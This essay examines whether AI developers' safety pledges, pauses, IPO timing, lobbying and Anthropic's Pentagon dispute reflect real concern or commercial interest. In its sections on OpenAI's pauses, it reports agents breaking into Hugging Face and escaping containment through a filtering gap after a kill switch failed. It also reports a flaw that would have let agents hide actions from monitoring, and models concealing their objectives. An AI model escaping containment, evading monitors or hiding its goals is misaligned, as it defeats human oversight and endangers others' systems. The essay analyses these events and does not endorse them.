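Regulation did not look likely in the short term when the companies signed, although it should have if they signed to pre-empt it. President Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of the signing that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

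Over a year or two, binding rules looked more plausible. Cruz was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with the Senate majority leader and a Democrat. Josh Hawley, another Republican, called that day for mandatory testing before release. California had just set up systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors, and Florida was trying to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Nor did the companies need to fear regulation very much for a cheap accord to be worthwhile. Suppose that a new model earns an extra $10 million a day and that a law like Warner's would delay its release by 30 days. The law would then cost $300 million per model. If signing the accord made such a law even 2 percentage points less likely, the expected saving would be $6 million per model, which would pay for a fair amount of auditing. (These figures are invented, and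 a developer could avoid some of the delay by giving the board access during its own tests.)

Opponents of regulation found the accord useful. Asked about new rules, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised what he called a "statement of principles" from the industry and did not commit to any legislation. But the evidence doesn't show that the accord stopped Warner's bill. The White House published the text later in the day, and Cruz gave other reasons for objecting, including that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

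In the accord, the signers agreed that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both told reporters the accord was "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, treated it more as a finished job, according to Basu. As with the 2023 commitments, a company could sign this text whether it wanted a law or hoped to avoid one.

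Developers also had a good reason to sign that had nothing to do with Congress. The president wanted an agreement and had invited their executives to the White House. In June he had asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). He also heads the federal government, a large buyer of AI, so a company that publicly refused to sign a page of promises might have suffered for it later.

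Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the White House lunch. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so they had no general objection to pledges. They may have seen the accord as a matter for companies whose models had caused the recent trouble. The list of six signatories could also depend as much on whom the White House approached as on who was willing to sign.

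The accord contains no promise to slow down, although Amodei had called for one on 12 September and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed the same day. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea without making similar commitments. A week later, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of violating antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The lawsuit gave companies a real legal reason to leave speed out of a joint agreement, but also an excuse for any that had never wanted to slow down.

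### Paris and Dumfries House

Six weeks after the accord, a different group of companies signed the Paris Call. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, as did Microsoft, which had not signed the accord. Google and Meta had signed the accord but did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, quotes the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the Call is too weak. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and it promises outside testing only "where appropriate".

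Cost is therefore an unconvincing reason for Google and Meta to have refused, and politics may be a better one. The US government did not sign, and both companies have long-running disputes with European regulators, so they may not have wanted to endorse a European initiative while the White House was promoting its own. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code fits this explanation, but Google signed the code, and three other American companies joined in Paris. Google or Meta may also have thought the text too weak to be worth signing, in which case refusing would not indicate indifference to risk.

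A month later Google signed the Dumfries House Principles, which are vaguer still. King Charles III had invited developers to a meeting in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs conferences on British and American relations, drafted the text over two months. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports a promise to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design", but it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Signing brought an appearance at Buckingham Palace and required almost nothing in return. Bénabou and Tirole's point that people do good partly to look good is enough to explain why Google signed.

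No single list of signers is good evidence about motive, because there are so few companies and the host and political setting differ each time. A researcher who looked only at the accord would conclude that Google takes collective safety more seriously than Microsoft does, but would conclude the opposite from the Paris Call alone.

### Scoring the promises of 2023

Compliance is harder to fake than a signature, but also harder to measure. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They used the wording of the eight commitments to create 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored each of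 the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each scored 67. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13.

Those top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. They averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other companies. In Responsible Care, by contrast, members performed worse than outsiders. The comparison between Forum members and other AI companies is flawed, however, because one indicator gave a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and most of the companies that earned it did so through their membership in the Frontier Model Forum.

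The study also found that companies in the first round of signing scored much higher than those in the second (69 percent against 45). Delmas and Montes-Sancho similarly found that early joiners did better among electric utilities. But the first round of AI companies consisted of the same six Forum members plus Inflection, a small developer that scored only 37 percent. Early signing, Forum membership and company size overlap so closely that we can't tell from the data which of them matters. The researchers guess that the first companies to sign already had practices closer to what the commitments demanded. If so, keeping the promises required little change, and their high scores are weak evidence of concern for others.

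The indicators give a better test of whether companies keep the promises that also serve them commercially. The last column of this table is a judgement about likely benefits and does not come from the study:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, of 16 | Likely commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Report what models can do** | 16 | Advertises the product |
| **Report inappropriate uses** | 15 | Helps to shift blame for misuse to the user |
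| **Share non-public risk information with other companies** | 9 | Some, through shared reputation |
| **Report safety evaluations** | 5 | Reassures some customers but may expose problems |
| **Test for every listed type of risk** | 2 | Little |
| **Share non-public risk information with government** | 2 | Little, and may invite regulation |
| **Help citizens understand AI** | 0 | Little |

The fairest comparison is between reports on capabilities and reports on safety evaluations, because both were part of the same promise to publish reports on important new models, and a company could have put them in the same document. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. According to the study, market forces clearly encourage companies to report capabilities. Some of the other 11 may not have released a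 model powerful enough to fall within the commitments, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Other results fit the commercial account less well. Companies scored highest, at 92 percent, on the promise to label AI-made images and audio. Much of that score came from companies that made no image or audio models and received full marks automatically, but the eight companies that did make them still averaged 84 percent. Labels probably help a company's reputation, but they do little to sell an image generator. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of an industry body that sets standards for such labels, so they had helped to design the method they adopted.

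The lowest score was for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Eleven companies scored zero. (The study's abstract gives an average of 17 percent and its results 23 percent, because Palantir has zero in the text but full marks in the detailed scores.) Yet even a company that cares only about profit has good reason to protect its weights from theft, and the commitments describe them as "core intellectual property". Most of the zeros probably mean that companies did not disclose their security measures, and some of the 16 hardly build models.

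### Disclosure and conduct

As that example shows, the scores' main weakness is that they measure what companies publish. A company could keep a promise without publicising it, or publish a policy that its staff ignore. The researchers also scored fairly leniently. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They also could not tell whether the pledge had changed any company's behaviour, which matters most for judging motive.

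OpenAI had the highest score of any company in the study, but its later history suggests that a high score doesn't guarantee good conduct. Lau and colleagues recount a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. One of the five points OpenAI missed was for giving its trust and safety team enough resources or authority, though 13 other companies missed that point too. The scores stop at the end of 2024, so they couldn't have reflected events in 2026, but the public would have had little warning from them.

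Most of the 2026 pledges are too new or too vague to score. The White House accord is the exception, because it now has some deadlines. In October the government's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the accord's six signers agreed to a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

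These promises are better than most from 2023 because outsiders can at least see whether a company has announced an auditor. They remain voluntary, and LaCasse notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. The timetable also sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could hire an auditor in December, meet every deadline, and still have no completed audit years later.

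## What AI developers did when safety was costly

Hiring an auditor costs a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars very little, so even full compliance with the White House accord would be weak evidence of its motives. Developers' conduct is better evidence when a safety measure reduces their sales, delays their work or weakens their position in the race. If the measure has no effect on regulation, the joining rule simplifies to *b* + *h* ≥ *c*.

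A company that accepts a large cost must therefore have a large market benefit (*b*) or a large concern for others (*h*), but its decision doesn't show which. A company's refusal to accept a small cost can be easier to interpret. If it won't spend 2 on a measure that it expects to work and that wouldn't hurt its sales, its *h* for that measure must be below 2.

### Promises to stop

A safety framework demands little of a developer until it requires the developer to hold something back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development among the features that developers' frameworks share. A developer with such a commitment must stop if a worrying capability appears before the matching safeguards are ready. That situation looked distant in 2023, but as it came closer, OpenAI and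 Anthropic both gave themselves more flexibility.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers OpenAI's legal duties, so the company can use the *Preparedness Framework* to promise more than the law requires.

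In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

The exception cost OpenAI nothing at the time and could later keep it from losing a market to a reckless competitor, so even a company interested only in profit would have reason to adopt it. There is also a reasonable safety argument for it. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding its own. The argument is weaker for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, because a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger from the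 first. OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can approve or reject the advice of the company's internal safety group. They would therefore judge whether a rival had made restraint pointless while also being responsible for the revenue that restraint would reduce.

Anthropic started with a stronger promise and retreated further. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements, except in an extreme emergency. A revision in October 2024 let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar exception six months later.

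The third version, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed to publishing regular risk reports. It has since repeated its argument against pausing alone. Downes (2026) relays its view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

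If that is right, even a deeply worried company would see almost no value in pausing alone, and dropping the promise is consistent with concern. But Anthropic was already in a race in 2023, so it could have made the same argument when it wrote the promise. It had hoped that other developers would match its practices, but by 2026 its largest rival had written itself an exception instead. Keeping the promise had also become far more expensive, because Anthropic had little revenue to lose in 2023, while in February 2026 its sales were running at about $14 billion a year. A company with no concern for others would also have dropped the promise at about that time, because the promise was starting to restrict what it could do.

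### Late reports and early warnings

A developer that stops can lose its lead, so even a worried company might reasonably refuse. Publishing a safety report is a much smaller sacrifice, yet in 2025 several developers released models without one. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first safety document about three weeks later. It said the release had been experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework, then released Grok 4 in July and published a report on it in August.

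A developer that has already tested its model needs perhaps a few weeks of staff time to write up the results. By the reasoning above, refusing to do so little suggests a small *h*. But this inference fails if *b* is negative, which it could be, since a report can hurt a company by exposing faults or showing rivals how it tests. A developer might also have been disorganised, or have thought the report would not make anyone safer. None of these explanations is flattering, but publishing a report three weeks late is much less serious than refusing to test. The episodes are stronger evidence that the companies put release dates ahead of promised paperwork than that they did not care about accidents.

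The September report in *The New York Times* about dismissed warnings at OpenAI is more serious because it concerns the safeguards themselves. A month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. On this account, managers made a judgement about priorities, whereas the newspaper described a decision about the release schedule. Both can be true, since managers who want to release on time have a reason to judge the remaining risks acceptable.

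OpenAI also estimates in its post that fuller monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for this. OpenAI began paying for the wider coverage only after a serious accident.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. Anthropic, which according to The Next Web's August report had said that it did not need to slow down, announced a delay of its own in November. The three differed in what stopped and in what had just happened:

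| | **OpenAI, August** | **OpenAI, September** | **Anthropic, November** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use by the newest models | Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of the next model |
| **For how long** | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | 20 September to 1 October | At least six weeks, from November to January |
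| **What carried on** | Smaller-scale training and tests | ChatGPT and sales of model access | Other research |
| **What had happened** | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a new model had critical hacking ability | A research model had got onto the internet | No incident, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two pauses add up to 25 days, which is more than a quarter of a three-month lead, and US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The actual loss was smaller, because researchers could do other work in the meantime. Customers noticed nothing, because the September pause affected only internal research, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also lost work on the training run in which the escape happened. According to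 the same report, it said it would not resume that run and would start a new one with more work on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend.

OpenAI said it paused training in September because of a containment failure. An agent working on a search task had used a gap in network traffic filtering to reach a public chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents attack the training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. The company said it had fixed the flaws before training resumed.

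A company with no concern for the public could easily have done all of this. Suppose a day's pause costs $10 million, so 11 days cost $110 million, and that without repairs there is a 5 percent chance of a much worse escape, which would cost the company $4 billion in damages and lost contracts. The expected loss is then $200 million, and repairs that prevent four-fifths of it save $160 million. After subtracting the cost of the pause, the company is $50 million better off, even with *h* at zero. These numbers are made up, but a developer that hopes to sell agents to banks and hospitals could well lose more than $4 billion if its agents attacked one.

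Liability strengthens the commercial case for a pause. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them might sue, and a court would judge a developer more harshly if it had not paused. A pause may also improve the product. An agent that breaks out of its environment to finish a task has learned to get its reward in a way its developer did not want, and customers don't want an assistant that breaks their security rules to finish a task.

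Publicity is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's September pause. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, which was convenient timing for a company that needs to look responsible. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the start of the pause to 20 September, and the announcement came on the 25th. OpenAI therefore gave up five days of training without public credit, although it may have expected the credit to come.

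OpenAI's restart is harder to reconcile with deep concern. On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It described a full safety case, meaning an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, as an "aspirational north star". It resumed training three days later. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, disclosed findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI could have asked them to check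 before it restarted if it had been willing to wait longer.

In August, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first and kept much other work on its latest models paused. A company that wanted only to release its next product would probably have chosen a different order, unless it needed the safety results to resume the other work.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

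Anthropic's delay in November is harder to attribute to accidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had decided it needed better alignment, and better security for its model weights, before training the next generation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says the company acted "proactively" and had no credible concern that an incident had occurred. But Anthropic's models had escaped from test environments over the summer, and according to 北京商报, the company had responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing inessential training. The November delay did not follow directly from an incident, but Anthropic had dealt with incidents only months earlier.

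Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and it would be nearly half of a three-month lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the median estimate from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI will advance, is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, so most of the work that leads to stronger models went on.

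The estimate weakens the case that Anthropic made a large sacrifice. If six weeks without pretraining hardly slow its progress, they may also do little harm to its business. But customers compare the models currently on sale, so a developer whose next model arrives six weeks late can lose contracts even if it reaches every later milestone on time. The forecast also leaves out the benefits Anthropic said it wanted. Better security could prevent a thief from copying the model and removing its safeguards, which would be worth having even if the pause did not delay dangerous capabilities.

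Anthropic also announced an experiment that may slow it down more. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland's group projects that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Anthropic would give up more by waiting as models improve, because the benefit of using the newest one for research would grow. Anthropic calls the wait experimental, so it can drop it without breaking a promise.

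Several commercial motives could explain the delay. Even a company that cares only about profit wants to protect its model weights from theft, and better alignment makes models easier to sell. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would cost the company very little, and nobody outside it can rule this out. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause, which is reasonable because many of Anthropic's staff are worried about AI.

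Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good makes the company's motives harder to separate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers, until other companies have to copy them. Amodei asks candidates who join because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. The plan is meant to make safety profitable. To the extent that it succeeds, each responsible practice raises *b*, and an observer can explain all of Anthropic's conduct without *h*, even if its founders chose the plan out of concern for the world.

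Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is only partly persuaded. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act in ways that are hard to see from outside. The paused model launches that Lotz (2026) mentions in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* are probably a better example of a sacrifice than the training delay, because the developer has already paid to build the finished model and earns nothing from customers while it stays off the market.

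### Two decisions about going public

Lotz also notes that Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Investors who bought at the listing therefore did so before the delay was public. The timing may not have been deliberate, and new shareholders could still punish the company by selling. But announcing the delay before the listing would have been a more costly signal, because a lower share price would have reduced the money Anthropic raised.

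Amodei (2026), in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticised Amodei the same month for being very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO" (initial public offering). Karpf argues that moral concern and self-interest cannot be aligned in this way, so the industry cannot be left to restrain itself.

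OpenAI postponed its listing, and Sam Altman gave safety as the reason. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him calling September 2026 "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. Delaying one of the largest share sales in history would be a major sacrifice if safety were the only reason for it.

But OpenAI was considering a 2027 listing before safety became the stated reason. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, traces three successive explanations for the date. The finance chief first told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. In June, reports said that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. The safety explanation appeared only in September. Ma adds that the recent listing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, had been a warning. It raised $85 billion,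 but the shares jumped and then quickly fell, and the wider markets were unsettled. OpenAI could afford to wait because it had announced $110 billion of private investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February, and with the market poor for selling shares, a delay might cost it nothing.

The safety explanation could still be partly true. Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI needs to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", and a private company can halt a training run without an immediate fall in its share price. But going public doesn't in itself make a model more dangerous, and Anthropic delayed a training run after it went public. The date a developer goes public is therefore a poor guide to how much it cares about risk.

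### A weaker model from Moonshot

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some of its model's capability to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one kept more than four-fifths of the improvement it would otherwise have made.

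Moonshot lost little of commercial value. Most customers want a model that writes and repairs software. Few legitimate customers choose one for its skill at breaking into computers, except security firms, which attack their clients' systems to test their defences. Moonshot also had reason to prevent misuse, because the Chinese government and foreign customers might have turned against the company if criminals had used the model in a large attack. It published the model's weights in November and could not recall them once people had downloaded them.

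The method still made sense for a worried developer. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to ignore instructions to refuse, so removing knowledge before training is one of the few safeguards likely to last after release. A purely cynical company could have trained the model to refuse obvious requests, kept the full 90.5 percent and advertised its safety anyway. Moonshot showed enough concern to accept a public score a few points lower, but it still released a model that was far better at hacking than its last one.

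### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest loss that any developer is known to have risked arose from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, a customer with a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon set a deadline and threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Amodei answered that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, and the Pentagon carried out its threat.

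The contract was a small loss. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's annual sales at the February rate. The designation was a much bigger threat, because military contractors would have to keep Claude out of their military work and might stop using it altogether to be safe. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A loss of $2 billion would have been about 14 percent of those annual sales. Anthropic was suing and so had reason to give a high figure, but the threat was plainly large compared with an 11-day pause.

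Anthropic spent months contesting its designation as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

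Commercial incentives could also explain Anthropic's refusal. Some of its employees might have left if it had given in, and they are expensive to replace. The dispute was also good advertising, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic may have expected the Pentagon to back down, since the military was already using Claude on classified networks. It may also have wanted to show large customers that it sets the terms of sale for its models.

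Profit alone explains Anthropic's refusal less well than it explains the pauses or any other loss that developers accepted. A developer that repairs its training environment avoids an accident that would have hurt it directly. Anthropic had no comparable accident to avoid, apart from the embarrassment or legal trouble that might follow if a weapon using Claude went wrong. It knew about the government's threatened penalty before it refused, and it could have ended the dispute by accepting the terms. It could not easily have predicted the scale of the advertising that followed. Refusing also gave a rival an opening, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

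Anthropic's refusal is less clearly evidence of concern for *global* risk. Mass surveillance of Americans mainly threatens civil liberties in one country. Autonomous weapons are closer to a global risk, and Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control them. Anthropic did not object to military work in general. It was also defending conditions it had written itself, so the case shows that a developer will accept losses for a principle, but not that it would accept them to keep a promise made jointly with its rivals.

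In the same week of February, Anthropic published the policy that dropped its promise to stop building stronger models even if its rivals continued. Yet it was prepared to lose its largest government customer over what others did with its models. One explanation is that its *h* was large enough for it to give up perhaps a tenth of its revenue, but not its place at the frontier. Another is that it expected its refusal to prevent some harm, but thought pausing alone would prevent none.

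## What AI developers and their staff say and lobby for

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic offered shares to investors, circulated a bill in Congress and publicly argued for slower AI development. Investors, legislators and the public wanted to hear different things, so comparing what the company told each group is more useful than reading any one statement.

### What Anthropic told investors

Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives the main figures from the draft prospectus that leaked in September. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion. It lost $42 billion, though about $34 billion of that was an accounting charge, and it had $518 billion of obligations for computing and infrastructure in the coming years. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue, and many large clients had no long-term contract.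 Slowing down is expensive for a company in this position, because it must still pay its suppliers if customers leave.

The official filing followed in October. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Nolan (2026) quotes some of the starker passages in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic told investors that people inside the company also worry about existential risk. It said its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

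These warnings are weak evidence of concern. American shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. A company with the same technology and no concern for anyone else would have good reason to publish much the same warnings. A prospectus exists to inform people who might buy shares, which weakens the complaint in Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, that Anthropic said little about the risks to everybody else.

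Readers also disagree about the filing's tone. Mills considers its warnings the most extreme in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Both descriptions could be fair, since most of those 69,800 words concern ordinary business problems. A company might include extreme warnings to avoid lawsuits but keep them short to protect its share price.

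Anthropic's statements to investors about its plans are more informative. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. This matches its public statements that pausing alone would be futile. If Anthropic had promised the public a sacrifice and privately assured investors that it would never make one, one of those statements would have been false. The consistency suggests that its leaders believe the argument, though it is also convenient for them.

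Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also sets out who could make the company give up profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Founder control can protect a company's concern for others (*h*) from outside investors, but it doesn't ensure that the founders have that concern, because it lets them act on whatever they value. For example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, which has refused more of the joint AI commitments than Anthropic has.

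### Messages from the OpenAI lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made private messages public. In a May 2015 email to Musk, Sam Altman proposed the laboratory that became OpenAI. Altman thought it almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and wrote that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He said the new laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". The laboratory had no product yet that a law could restrict, so the promise required no sacrifice. Altman also wanted help from Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI.

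Greg Brockman, another founder, kept private notes in 2017, when the founders were arguing about turning OpenAI into a profit-making company. In them he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers quoted the notes out of context. The notes do show that Brockman was thinking about money, but he could also have wanted AI to be safe. Neither document explains why OpenAI later signed any particular framework.

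### Anthropic's bill in Congress

A draft bill is better evidence than an essay or an email because the company would have to obey it if Congress enacted it. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic said the bill contained proposals it had advocated since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

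According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to meet the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's law and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Outside evaluators would check the developers and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.

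Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the case that Anthropic's version is weaker:

- **Evaluators:** They could certify themselves and would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
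- **Court orders:** A judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.
- **State powers:** Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
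- **Later changes:** The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

The last of these is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the problem. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a full day to say hello. Someone who thinks legislators are that slow would presumably want an agency that can update the rules without them.

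Hashim thinks the draft handles security, containment failures and the automation of AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. But he also thinks Anthropic's business interests prevailed, and that passing the bill could forestall a stronger law. This is the kind of pre-emption that Maxwell and colleagues modelled, except that the company would offer a weak law instead of improving voluntarily. The timing is consistent with pre-emption, since stronger state laws were on the way.

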